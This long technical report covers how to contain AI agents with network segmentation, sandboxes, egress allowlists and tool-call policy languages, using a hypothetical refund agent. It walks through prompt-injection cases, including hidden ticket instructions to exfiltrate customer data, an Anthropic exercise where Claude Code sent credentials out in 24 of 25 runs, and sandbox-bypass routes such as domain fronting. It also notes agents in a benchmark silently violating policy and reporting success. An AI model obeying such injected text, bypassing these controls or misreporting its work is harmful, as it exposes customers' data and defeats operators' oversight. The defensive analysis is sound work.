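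Private links protect tool servers by limiting which networks can connect to them. The operator gives a server an address inside their own network and switches off public access, so a thief on the internet can't connect even with a valid password. To test this, the operator tries to connect once from outside, which should fail, and once from the agent's zone, which should work. A private link does not restrict what the agent asks the server to do once connected.

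The isolation may also have gaps the operator can't close. According to Microsoft's *Agent Service and network access*, hosted agents load their images from a registry that must stay reachable at a public address, and operators can't add a virtual network for such agents to an existing account.

### The sandbox in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a built-in sandbox for shell commands. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the user lists the files and domains that commands may use, and the operating system enforces those limits on every command and every process a command starts. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the script is therefore subject to the same limits as the command that launched it.

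The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. On Linux, commands run in a separate network environment, and a relay carries their traffic to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the requested hostname and prompts the user about new domains. By default it doesn't decrypt traffic, so domain fronting remains possible.

The proxy only handles traffic that programs send to it. Most command-line tools follow the standard proxy settings, but the `fetch()` function in Node.js ignores them by default. Inside the sandbox, a program that skips the proxy fails to connect. If an operator sets the proxy variables but leaves the normal network route open, the same program connects directly to the internet.

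The sandbox restricts only shell commands. The built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) still run directly on the user's machine. If a user connects Claude Code to an email server through MCP, for example, the sandbox's allowlist doesn't govern that server's connections. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine puts these parts inside the boundary too.

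### Segments bound to identity

Network addresses don't reliably identify agents. A platform may start an agent for a single conversation and shut it down minutes later, and another program can then receive the same address. An identity-bound segment instead identifies each workload by a certificate that links a name to a cryptographic key. The workload proves that it holds the key each time it connects.

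Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, describe an open-source platform that works this way. Agyn runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. In the refund agent's case, it would work as follows:

1. A message arrives, and the platform starts a pod, which is a group of containers that run together. One container holds the agent program. The tool servers run in separate containers beside it.
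2. The platform gives this instance of the agent its own certificate. It also delivers each secret to the container that needs it, so the mail password goes to the mail tool's container and never to the agent's.
3. The agent connects to a platform service. Each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching key, before any application code runs. This is mutual authentication.
4. The platform's gateway reads the agent's identity from the connection and passes it along, so that every later service has it too. Rules based on the agent's attributes determine which services it may reach, with default deny for the rest.
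5. After five minutes without activity, by default, the platform stops the pod and deletes its network identity. The files and the conversation history remain for the next message.

A hidden instruction to print the mail password would fail here, because the model has never received the password and the agent's container doesn't hold it. A hidden instruction to send an email would still work, because the agent can call the mail tool, which uses the password on its behalf, just as the Tymshare compiler used the company's access to the billing file. Benkovich and Valkov claim that even a compromised model can't leak credentials or reach unauthorized services, but their claim doesn't cover what the model may do with authorized ones.

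The containers in a pod have separate files and processes but share the loopback interface, the internal network connection that programs on one machine use to communicate. A compromised tool server can't read another server's password from disk, but it may still be able to send that server requests unless each server checks its callers. Benkovich and Valkov also list finer connection rules as future work.

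Agyn's developers evaluated the platform by filling in a table that compares its features with those of four other platforms. The evaluation included no attacks, so the paper is good evidence that someone can build this architecture but doesn't show how it performs against an attacker.

### Microsoft Foundry's egress policy

Imam (2026), in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, introduces a preview feature of Foundry, Microsoft's service for building and hosting agents. The feature attaches a list of permitted destinations to an agent from outside its code. Microsoft doesn't intend the preview for production use. In Imam's example, an invoice agent needs a finance service and a vendor service, but a document might contain an unfamiliar upload link, or a new software library might contact an address the developer didn't expect. A check inside one of the agent's tools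 would miss these requests if they didn't pass through that tool.

The operator starts with a definition that contains one rule allowing the finance host, one allowing the vendor host, and a default action of "Deny" for everything else. Imam recommends exact hostnames over wildcards because a reviewer can immediately see what they permit. Connections that Foundry itself requires stay open regardless of the definition.

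The definition is part of a larger policy, which must be attached to the agent. Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* explains this step for content filters, which use the same kind of policy. The agent's own definition names the policy by its full identifier. If the operator leaves out this setting, the agent runs without the content guardrail. If they include the setting but no name, Foundry applies a default policy. A policy file therefore has no effect unless the running version of the agent refers to it, so someone has to check that it does.

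Imam starts the network rules in audit mode so that the operator can observe the agent's calls and find legitimate destinations missing from the list before enforcing anything. Rose and colleagues expected a similar tuning period for any default-deny system. At this stage unlisted destinations remain reachable, even though the file sets the default action to "Deny" and a separate setting for the surrounding policy to "Blocking".

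In enforced mode, the platform blocks connections to destinations that no rule allows. Imam advises testing one permitted call and one that should fail. Both tests are necessary, because an agent without any policy would pass the first and an agent with a broken network would pass the second. The log is then needed to confirm that the policy caused the refusal, since a faulty server can also return an error.

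One successful test may not cover every route an agent's traffic can take. According to Microsoft's documentation, a hosted agent in a customer's virtual network sends its own traffic through one network interface, while calls to tool servers go through a separate proxy. An ordinary web request tests only the agent's own interface, so an operator should also try to reach a forbidden destination through a tool.

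### Rules for the refund agent

The shop's rules could look like this in plain pseudocode:

```
zone refund-agent:
    refuse all outgoing connections except to:
        ticket-tool
        customer-tool
        payment-tool
        mail-tool
        model-proxy
    answer name lookups for these five only
    log every refusal

zone mail-tool:
    accept connections from refund-agent only
    refuse all outgoing connections except to:
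        mail.provider.example

zone model-proxy:
    accept connections from refund-agent only
    remove any key in the request and add the shop's key
    refuse all outgoing connections except to:
        api.model.example
```

The other three tools would have zones of the same kind. The model proxy is there because of the Claude Cowork attack. The shop's model runs at an outside company, and without this rule an attacker could supply their own key and collect data in an account at that company.

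| Attempt | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty library in the agent program uploads records to `collector.example` | Refused | The host is not on the list |
| The agent program connects straight to the customer database | Refused | The list contains the customer tool, not the database |
| The agent looks up 500 customers through the customer tool | Allowed | The agent needs this tool for every refund |
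| The agent emails the 500 records to the attacker | Allowed | The agent may use the mail tool, and the mail tool may use its provider |

The last attempt is the attack in the ticket. Giving the mail tool its own zone doesn't stop this attack, because the tool connects only to its mail provider, and the provider delivers the message from its own machines. Only a rule on the call's arguments could check the recipient.

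### Settings that appeared to block traffic

Operators have repeatedly found, and vendors have documented, network restrictions that look active but let traffic through. One cause is software that doesn't behave as documented. The documentation for Claude Code's sandbox said that an empty list of allowed domains meant no network access, but a test described on the blog my-papermod-site found that this setting allowed connections to any server on the internet. An operator who tested only whether the agent could still do its work would not have noticed the fault. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.55 and registered a vulnerability, CVE-2025-66479, for the underlying library.

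An agent can end up running without its sandbox. GitLab runs its agents in Anthropic's sandbox software, which needs certain privileges on the machine. If those are missing, the job runs unsandboxed and logs a warning. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes such jobs fail, though GitLab can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own container image. Claude Code has a similar option, and Jiangren's *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a tutorial, recommends turning it on wherever an organization relies on the sandbox for security. The argument for fail-safe defaults applies here, because people notice when a job fails.

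Mark Bartlett, who writes InsiderLLM, found another silent failure on his own Ubuntu machines. In systemd, the program that manages services on Linux, he gave an ordinary user's services a setting that is supposed to cut off the network, but all their traffic still got through. He also wrote a firewall rule to restrict only the agent's user account, and it rejected the last packets of every other user's connections. These are one person's tests on one version of Linux, but anyone with a similar machine can repeat them in minutes.

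A restriction may also be in a mode that doesn't enforce it. Microsoft's Azure sandboxes have three levels of traffic inspection, and only full inspection enforces a default of "Deny". Partial inspection doesn't support deny rules, and with no inspection the traffic bypasses the policy. *Manage network policies for serverless egress control*, from the data platform company Databricks, describes a dry-run mode that records violations without blocking them. However, the dry-run option for AI model serving still enforces the policy on calls to MCP services and outside models, so violations there are blocked, even if the operator expects them only to be logged.

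Finally, traffic may take a path the rule doesn't cover. Treasure AI, which sells an agent platform for customer data, documents a connector that makes its requests from the company's own service instead of the agent's sandbox, so a rule that blocks the host has no effect on them. The audit log records these requests as allowed, which would reveal the problem to someone who had read only the policy.

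### How much exposure a segment removes

To measure a segment's effect properly, testers would run the same attacks from the agent's position with and without the segment, then count the services the attacker reached and the data that got out. An exercise at Anthropic covers only the case without a segment. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs of the same prompt.

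Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, such as an egress rule that blocks the upload and a file boundary that hides the credentials. The rate of 24 in 25 was measured, but the benefit of the egress rule is inferred from how such rules work. That inference is safe for an address that is not on the allowlist, but the attack on Claude Cowork showed that it is wrong for an upload to a permitted service.

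Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) survey defences for systems in which several models work together in *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust*. They argue that cooperation between models gives an attacker more ways to move from one part of the system to another, and that perimeter defences can't contain this movement. They base this argument on how these systems are designed, so quantifying the benefit of segmentation would require experiments on running systems.

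The measured effect of segmentation can depend on what is counted. Suppose the shop's agent can reach all 25 internal services before segmentation and only five afterwards, an 80% reduction. If one of those five is a customer tool that returns any record on request, the agent can still reach as many customer records as before. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 80% reduction, although the number of reachable records is what matters to the shop's customers.

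### Identity first or network first

Anthropic published a guide to zero trust for AI agents in May 2026, and security companies disagree about which control it puts first. Anthropic's announcement, *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), lists the guide's contents but does not rank identity controls against network controls. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) says the guide makes identity-based isolation the primary control and network segmentation only a backstop. A summary on the site BestHub also calls segmentation a fallback.

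Outsiders can't easily check this because, according to anonymous notes at jc-aiwiki, the public file contains only 8 of the guide's 34 pages and ends before the implementation part. Pomerium's summary also differs from Anthropic's announcement, calling the guide's three levels Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced instead of Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. The guide probably does contain the ranking, since two accounts report it, but the exact wording and any qualifications remain uncertain.

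Pomerium justifies the ranking by arguing that an attacker who reaches a network boundary can pass through it if the services on the other side accept any caller. Each service should therefore accept connections only from the callers its policy names. Abrams (2026), in *Using Microsegmentation to Contain Autonomous AI Agents*, draws a different lesson from the same guide. The guide judges a control by whether it makes an attack impossible or merely tedious, since an automated attacker has unlimited patience. Abrams argues that a missing network path makes an attack impossible, so an agent with no business need for a database should have no path to it. The Identity Defined Security Alliance, an industry group, applies the same test but concludes that network segmentation merely creates friction.

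Nearly everyone in this dispute sells a related product, though their arguments still need to be tested on their merits. Pomerium sells an access product that checks identity. NetFoundry (2026), which maintains the identity-based network that Agyn uses, promotes authorization by service in a press release. Abrams is a product marketing manager at Akamai, which sells segmentation. Aviatrix (2026), which sells network controls, claims that an agent's runtime can be deceived but the network cannot. Anthropic sells the agents.

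Pomerium's argument holds for services inside the operator's network. If the customer database accepts every connection from the agent's zone, any compromised program in that zone can query it. A certificate check would stop programs that lack the right key. But a service can only check a caller that has already reached it, so any program with a network path to the service can exploit a flaw in the code that runs before the check. Removing the path prevents that program from reaching the flaw.

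The argument fails for outbound data. An attacker's server will accept stolen records from anyone, so a check at the receiving end is useless. An egress allowlist can block the connection, which is why Anthropic recommends one after its phishing exercise. The network rule is therefore the primary control for outside destinations, regardless of the guide's general ranking.

Aviatrix's claim that nobody can deceive the network is too strong. Domain fronting deceives a proxy that relies on hostnames, and the upload from Claude Cowork worked without deceiving the network because it went to a permitted host. An identity check eventually stopped that upload, when Anthropic's new proxy began rejecting keys that didn't belong to the session.

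Abrams also claims too much about stopping attacks that combine two permitted tools, such as a customer database and an email tool. He proposes isolating the environment that sends email from the one that stores data, and calls process-level rules a "silver bullet" for this threat. In the shop, however, the records travel from the customer tool to the agent and then to the mail tool. Blocking the direct path between the two tools would leave this route open, and process-level rules would allow it because every process on it is genuine. Isolation would help against a different attack, in which someone takes over the mail tool and uses it to query the database directly.

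The products differ less than the slogans suggest. Akamai attaches its network rules to the cryptographic identity of a process, and Agyn's certificates determine which services an agent can reach over the network. In practice, the two positions still differ on where the check happens, and older systems often determine where it can happen. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, notes that large organizations have many systems that can't support modern identity checks. If the shop's customer database is one of them, the shop can put a certificate-checking gateway in front of it, but the gateway protects the database only if a network rule blocks every other path to it.

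## Experiments with rules on single tool calls

A rule on a tool call can check the recipient of an email, which a firewall can't. Researchers have tested such rules mainly against prompt injection, and in one case against an agent's ordinary mistakes.

### How a call gets its answer

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe an open-source program that runs an agent and carries out its tool calls. It handles each call as follows:

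1. The model proposes a call. The program holds it, decodes the arguments and looks up the tool. If the tool doesn't exist or the arguments are malformed, the model gets an error message.
2. The program gathers the facts the rules refer to, such as the tool's name, its arguments, whether it can change anything, and the state of the session. A gateway that serves several agents also needs the identity of the agent and of the user behind it.
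3. It compares these facts with the rules.
4. It allows the call, denies it or asks a person.
5. It logs the decision. If the call goes ahead, it also logs the start and the end. After a denial, it tells the model not to seek the same result by another route.

Jin and colleagues write the decision as a function:

D: T × A × Σ × 𝒫 → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

T is the set of tools, A the set of possible arguments, Σ the state of the running program, and 𝒫 the policy in force. PROMPT means asking a person. In the kettle example, the inputs are `issue_refund`, the order number and amount, the current session, and the shop's rules. The ticket's wording is not an input, so it can affect the answer only by changing one of these four. There is no separate term for the agent's identity. Agentao may not need one because it runs inside a single host application, but a shop with several agents would have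 to record each agent's identity in the state.

Each rule has the form ⟨q_n, q_a, q_s, o⟩, where q_n, q_a and q_s test the tool's name, the arguments and the state, and o is the outcome if all three tests succeed. Agentao applies fixed safety checks first, then any denials set for the run, then the host application's rules, and finally the rules of the current mode, such as read-only. Among the host's rules, the first match decides, so a broad "allow" overrides a narrower "deny" further down the list.

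If no rule matches, Agentao asks a person when the tool's description requires confirmation, and otherwise allows the call. Jin and colleagues say that the procedure fails closed when authority is ambiguous, but this last step allows any registered tool by default. If a developer at the shop added an `export_customers` tool and forgot to mark it as requiring confirmation, the agent could use it without anyone's approval.

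In one of their examples, which is similar to the refund agent, an agent that answers support tickets may send a reply only if its confidence is at least 0.9. The model fills in the confidence as one of the arguments, so a model influenced by a hostile ticket can write 0.95, and the rule would allow the reply. Jin and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and did no quantitative evaluation, so Agentao is evidence that the mechanism can be built, but not that it resists attacks.

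### Cedar and AgentCore Policy

AWS sells a version of this mechanism as AgentCore Policy, the rules engine for its tool gateway. AWS announced a preview in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) and opened the service to all customers in March 2026. The rules are written in Cedar, an authorization language AWS developed. Each rule either permits or forbids a tool call. It names a principal (the caller), an action (the tool) and a resource (the gateway), and can add conditions.

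According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the service allows a call only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does, so it denies any call that matches no rules. The order of the rules makes no difference, so nobody can override a forbid rule by placing a permit rule above it. During an incident, an operator can stop every tool by adding one forbid rule without conditions.

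A rule can still differ from what its author meant. In AWS's worked example, the written requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule allows only amounts below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

Some of the facts a Cedar rule relies on are more trustworthy than others. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that a customer's tier comes from a login token, which the model can't alter, while an order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. A later example in the post refuses refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but takes that date from the tool's inputs. If the model fills in that field, a hidden instruction could get it to enter a recent date for a two-year-old order. The payment service should look up the date itself.

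Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests. This makes it possible to translate a set of rules into logical formulas and check them against every possible request. AWS gives several mistakes that its analysis finds:

- A rule requires a customer to be both gold and platinum, so it can never permit anything.
- One rule permits gold customers' refunds below $100, while another forbids their refunds below $500, so the permission has no effect.
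- An edit to an exception looks stricter but newly allows an order of 73 limited-edition items.

The analysis checks each rule's logic and compares the rules with each other. It can't detect that someone typed a ceiling of 5,000 when the shop wanted 500.

The same mechanism lets the gateway hide any tool that the rules would always deny. AWS argues that a model can't try to call a tool it hasn't been shown. An attacker could name the tool in a ticket, though, so the gateway still has to refuse any call to it.

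### The refund agent's rules

Plain Cedar can enforce a refund ceiling. It usually can't enforce the rule that an email may go only to the ticket's own customer, because the call contains the recipient but not the customer's address on file. It could do so if the agent carried a login token containing that address.

AWS released an extension of Cedar in August 2026 that can refer to earlier calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes the language, Dogwood, and AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how to permit a bank transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. The shop can use the same pattern. With shortened names, its rules might be:

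```
permit (principal, action == "read_ticket", resource);

permit (principal, action == "issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 200 };

permit (principal, action == "lookup_customer", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h "read_ticket"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        output.customerId: context.input.customerId }
};

permit (principal, action == "send_email", resource)
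when temporal {
    formerly within 1h "read_ticket"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        output.customerEmail: context.input.to }
};
```

The last rule allows an email only if `read_ticket` returned the recipient's address within the past hour. The ticket tool must take that address from the customer's login, not from the message, and return it in its own field.

| Call | Answer | Reason |
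|---|---|---|
| Look up the ticket's customer | Allow | The number matches the ticket |
| Look up a second customer | Deny | No permit rule matches |
| Email records to an outside address | Deny | No ticket returned that address |
| Email a confirmation to the ticket's customer | Allow | The address matches the ticket |
| Refund 900 euros | Deny | The amount is above the ceiling |
| Refund 180 euros five times | Allow | Each refund is below the ceiling |

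The lookup rule and the email rule each block the attack in the ticket. The shop still needs both, because an attacker with an account could ask for the records to be sent to their own registered address. The email rule would permit that message, and only the lookup rule would keep other people's data out of it.

The five refunds get through because the ceiling applies to each call separately. Dogwood can also add up amounts over a period, but whoever writes the rule must choose which events to add. InfoQ gives the example of a $5,000 limit and three simultaneous transfers of $2,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, and it then denies the third.

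Each session has its own history, and according to AWS's *Temporal policies* the caller supplies the session's identifier. A new session starts with an empty history, so a rule that requires an earlier event will refuse the call, while a rule that limits the number or total of calls will start counting again from zero. AWS warns against relying on such limits to stop a determined caller. The shop's own software, not the model, should therefore open one session per ticket. If all the morning's tickets shared a session, the agent could send Anna's record to any customer whose ticket it had read in the past hour.

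Rules that depend on earlier events also can't use Cedar's formal analysis, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. If an operator moves the email rule from plain Cedar to Dogwood, the rule can use a fact it needs, but the operator loses the automatic check for contradictions.

### Rules written for each task

A fixed policy has to allow everything that any task might need. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a personal assistant that needs `send_email` when its user asks it to update Alice. When the user asks for a summary of unread mail, the tool is useful only to an attacker.

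Progent has a language model read the user's task and the list of tools, then write rules for that task alone. Ordinary code checks each call against these rules. Forbid rules take precedence, as in Cedar, and the code blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives the reason for the block and can continue its task. An operator can instead choose to end the run or ask the user.

An agent may discover only halfway through a task what the task requires. In Shi and colleagues' main example, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice, who turns out to be asking for a summary on Slack. Progent then asks the model for new rules, which must allow Slack messages, but by then the model has read outside text that may be hostile.

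To stop an attacker from gaining permissions this way, Progent compares the old rules with the proposed ones. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P refused. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, makes this comparison. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink. On AgentDojo, one of the two benchmarks, 6% of the updates needed approval.

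AgentDojo plants hostile instructions in the results of tools for banking, Slack, travel and office work. The other benchmark, ASB, has ten scenarios and five attack templates. OpenAI's gpt-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the rules.

| Test | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, first set of rules only | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, with updates | 39.9% | 1.0% |
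| ASB, with updates | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Shi and colleagues report that the agent's task completion held up on both benchmarks. Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the rules the model wrote before it read any outside text. This is encouraging because an attacker who can only plant text in tool results cannot influence that step.

In the main experiments, Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user. This made the test harsh, but it also meant that the solver's guarantee gave no protection. The low rates with updates therefore depended on the model not proposing dangerous rules after reading hostile text. People also wrote part of the policy, including a general permission for harmless read-only tools, so the figures reflect a mixture of human and model rules.

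*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead the update step to relax the rules. The solver detects when the rules are relaxed, but this helps only if someone then refuses the change.

The guarantee has another gap, which refusing expansions would not close. It covers how many calls the rules allow, but not whether they are the right ones. Suppose the shop's first set of rules allows email to any address because the agent hasn't read the ticket yet. The ticket gives a new address for the customer, which actually belongs to the attacker, and the model proposes restricting email to that address. Because this narrows the rules, Progent accepts it without anyone's approval, and the agent may then email only the attacker.

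Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need no extra permissions, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer one valid product over another. In the shop, a customer's lie about a broken kettle would also be excluded. Progent also doesn't check the agent's answers to the user.

### Checks that raised task success

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found a setting where simple checks increased the number of tasks completed, though people usually expect security checks to reduce it. They credit AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) with establishing this kind of enforcement, in which rules can block an agent's action before it happens. Their own study measured how such enforcement affects task success.

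The experiments used the airline part of τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer and the benchmark then inspects the final state of the database. The model is told to follow the airline's policy document, but the tools don't enforce it. For example, the cancellation tool cancels any existing booking, even when doing so violates the policy. Nothing in the run reveals the error, and the agent may report success. With gpt-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, 78% of the failures were silent in this way.

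Reddy and colleagues wrote four checks in ordinary code. Each reads the proposed call and the database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason:

- The agent may cancel a booking only if its fare, timing, insurance and flight status permit it.
- A baggage change must respect the free allowance and must not remove bags.
- The agent may not change the number of passengers.
- The agent must read a record before it writes to it.

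They ran 50 tasks five times each, with and without the checks, and then repeated the gpt-4o-mini experiment with 15 new runs per task.

| Agent model | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeat | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The checks raise the success rate because a forbidden cancellation ruins the final state and fails the task. If a check stops the cancellation, the agent can still get the task right. On the 26 tasks where a check blocked something, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks on all five attempts with the checks, compared with 8% without them.

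The result for gpt-4o-mini is solid for this benchmark. The result for gpt-5.2 is less certain, because nobody repeated it and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Still, the checks blocked something in 43 of 250 gpt-5.2 runs, which shows that a much stronger model also attempted forbidden changes.

In one task, similar to the hostile ticket, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across several models and settings, agents with the checks handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The lie didn't affect the check because the check took the facts from the database. However, the customer lied to the agent directly, and the experiment included no prompt injection attacks.

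Blocking a tool call doesn't always help the agent complete its task. In one case, the same check kept blocking the agent, and it failed all five attempts. With gpt-5.2, results got worse on three tasks where the checks had intervened. Part of the gain may also come from the reason given with each rejection, which the agent can use to fix the call.

A call is allowed if its check crashes, because Reddy and colleagues didn't want their own programming errors to block legitimate work. That is reasonable in an experiment about reliability, but a shop should block a refund if the check crashes, since an attacker might find an input that causes the crash.

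Checks of this kind add little where the tool already enforces the policy. In τ²-bench's retail part, the tools already reject forbidden changes, and adding the checks lowered the number of successful runs from 40 to 37 out of 64. The difference could be due to chance, although a programming error in the checks also blocked some corrected attempts. If the refund agent's payment service already rejects payment for an undelivered order, repeating that rule at the gateway creates another place where an error can occur.

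### Where the rules come from

People wrote all the checks in the airline experiment. Reddy and colleagues compared each block with the correct solution to the task. They audited five candidates, including one they left out of the main set.

| Check | Blocks | Correct blocks | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
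| Basic economy fares | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

In total, 63 of the 320 blocks were wrong, or about one in five, and the baggage check caused 40 of them. That check was perfectly consistent but nearly always wrong. A trial in log-only mode would reveal a faulty rule like this.

Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation check, but their evidence is mixed. It was the only check whose removal lowered task success, but the drop was only 2 points, compared with a total gain of about 12. Removing any other check raised success, even the passenger check, which never blocked a correct call, so a correct block can evidently still lower the agent's benchmark score.

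A model can also draft permanent rules for a person to review. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* describes how AgentCore turns an English sentence into Cedar. It advises against vague phrases such as "when the amount is reasonable", and against "A or B and C", which has two readings. Software then checks that the draft refers to real tools and doesn't permit or deny everything. AWS says in its post on Cedar that feedback from these checks makes the drafts significantly more accurate, but gives no figure. A draft that misreads "A or B and C" could pass all these checks, so the human reviewer remains the main safeguard.

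Progent's rules for single tasks don't normally get that review. The system can ask a person to approve every initial policy, but this would bring back much of the work that the model was supposed to save. In the security tests, 1.0% of AgentDojo attacks and 3.9% of ASB attacks still succeeded. Comparing these rates with the airline audit can't show whether people or models write better rules, because the audit measured wrong blocks on ordinary tasks, Progent's rates measure successful attacks, and the two experiments used different agents and tasks.

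Rules could also come from logs, by permitting whatever the agent did during a trial period. Neither Progent nor the airline experiment tested this. The main risk to task completion is that the rules would block a legitimate call because it was too rare to appear in the log. If one ticket in 2,000 needs such a call, a log of 1,000 tickets has a 61% chance of not containing it. The rules would also permit any attack that happened during the trial, unless someone noticed it. Logs record which calls occurred but not why, so the shop could learn from them that its agent emails many different outside addresses, but not that each address should belong to the ticket's customer.

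### Attackers who know the rules

AgentDojo and ASB existed before Progent, so nobody designed their attacks to get around its rules. An attacker who knew the shop's policy would ask for five refunds of 180 euros instead of one of 900, or invent a change of address. To measure how well the rules withstand such attempts, testers would have to show them to an attacker, who could then revise the hostile text until an attack succeeded. Progent's 1.0% comes from a fixed set of attacks, so it doesn't measure what a persistent attacker could achieve.

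The size of the gain also depends on the choice of tasks. On eight airline tasks picked because they contained many forbidden changes, the checks raised success by 30 points instead of 12. Reddy and colleagues report the lower figure as their main result, but they wrote the checks and tested them on the same 50 tasks. They repeated the test with new runs of those tasks, which rules out luck but not a close fit between the checks and the tasks. They suggest freezing the checks and trying them on tasks that the people who wrote the checks have never seen.

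These tests also cover few tools compared with some real deployments. The airline checks concern a handful of ways to change a booking, few enough for a careful person to think through, while AWS describes agents with hundreds of tools. As Schneider warned, the more tools an agent has, the harder it is for a rule to cover every way of sending information. Even a rule on `send_email` may miss a recipient if the tool accepts a copy recipient and the rule checks only the main one.

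The shop will also have to loosen its rules for unusual cases such as returned gifts, where the agent needs the giver's record. If the shop adds an exception for gifts and Anna returns one, a hidden instruction in her ticket can make the agent look up the giver and email Anna the giver's home address. The email rule permits the message because it compares the recipient with the ticket and cannot check whose data the message contains.

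## Experiments with rules that follow data from one call to the next

To keep the gift-giver's home address out of Anna's email, the shop needs a rule about whose data a message contains. Information-flow control makes such rules possible by labeling each piece of data that enters the system, carrying the label over to everything derived from that data, and checking the label where data leaves.

### Labels on the refund agent's data

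A label can have a trust part, which records whether an outsider could have written the data, and a secrecy part, which records who may receive it. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, write the secrecy part as a set of tags. If an item x has the tags ℓ(x), and a destination d has clearance for the tags c(d), then x may go to d only if

ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d)

Anything derived from several items takes on all their tags, and it counts as untrusted if any of the items was untrusted.

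Suppose Ben bought Anna's gift. His record is tagged "Ben", hers is tagged "Anna", and Anna's inbox is cleared only for "Anna". The ticket's text is untrusted, while the address from Anna's login is trusted. The shop checks both parts of the label when the agent calls `send_email`.

| Email | Source of the recipient's address | Tags on the text | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund confirmation to Anna | Her login | Anna | Allow |
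| Ben's home address to Anna | Her login | Anna, Ben | Deny |
| Customer records to an outsider | The ticket | Many customers | Deny |
| Refund confirmation to a new address | The ticket | Anna | Deny |

The text of every confirmation is also untrusted because it responds to a ticket, so the shop can apply its trust rule only to the recipient. The last row might describe an honest customer who has lost access to an old mailbox.

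The table assumes that the shop can tell which items went into each email. This is difficult with a language model, because it can draw on anything in its context and its output doesn't show which parts it used. To be safe, the shop has to give every output the labels of everything the model has read. Once the agent has opened Ben's record to process the return, all its later text has Ben's tag, and the check would block even an email to Anna that reads "Your refund is on its way." The main objection to information-flow control for agents is that labels spread in this way until they block useful work.

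### Keeping outside text away from the planner

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from untrusted data. A model writes a plan from the user's request alone, before any outside text comes in. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the plan and labels each value separately. If a step needs something from a piece of text, a model without tools extracts it. For the shop, the plan might be:

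1. Read the ticket and extract the order number.
2. Look up the order and check that it belongs to the customer who logged in.
3. Refund the price shown in the order.
4. Email a confirmation to the address from the login.

A hidden instruction in the ticket can't add a step to this plan. It can change the order number, but that value is labeled untrusted, and the second step checks it against the login. Only values computed from Ben's address would inherit its tag, so the confirmation to Anna would go through. But the plan must anticipate every kind of ticket, including one from a customer who wants a replacement lid instead of a refund.

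FIDES, from Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), tracks trust and secrecy labels while the model continues to plan between calls. To limit how far labels spread, it can store a tool's result so that the model can refer to it without reading it. The result's label then doesn't affect the rest of the model's context. The refund agent could pass Ben's record to the payment tool this way, without having Ben's address in its context.

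In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with 60 user tasks. In AgentDyn, the agent often has to learn from outside text whom to write to or what to buy, and some instructions in that text are legitimate. On AgentDojo, CaMeL kept attack success at or below 0.2%, but the agent completed only 18% to 31% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model, compared with 65% to 88% without a defence. On AgentDyn, the agent completed no ordinary tasks with any of the four models. ACE, another system that plans first, also completed none.

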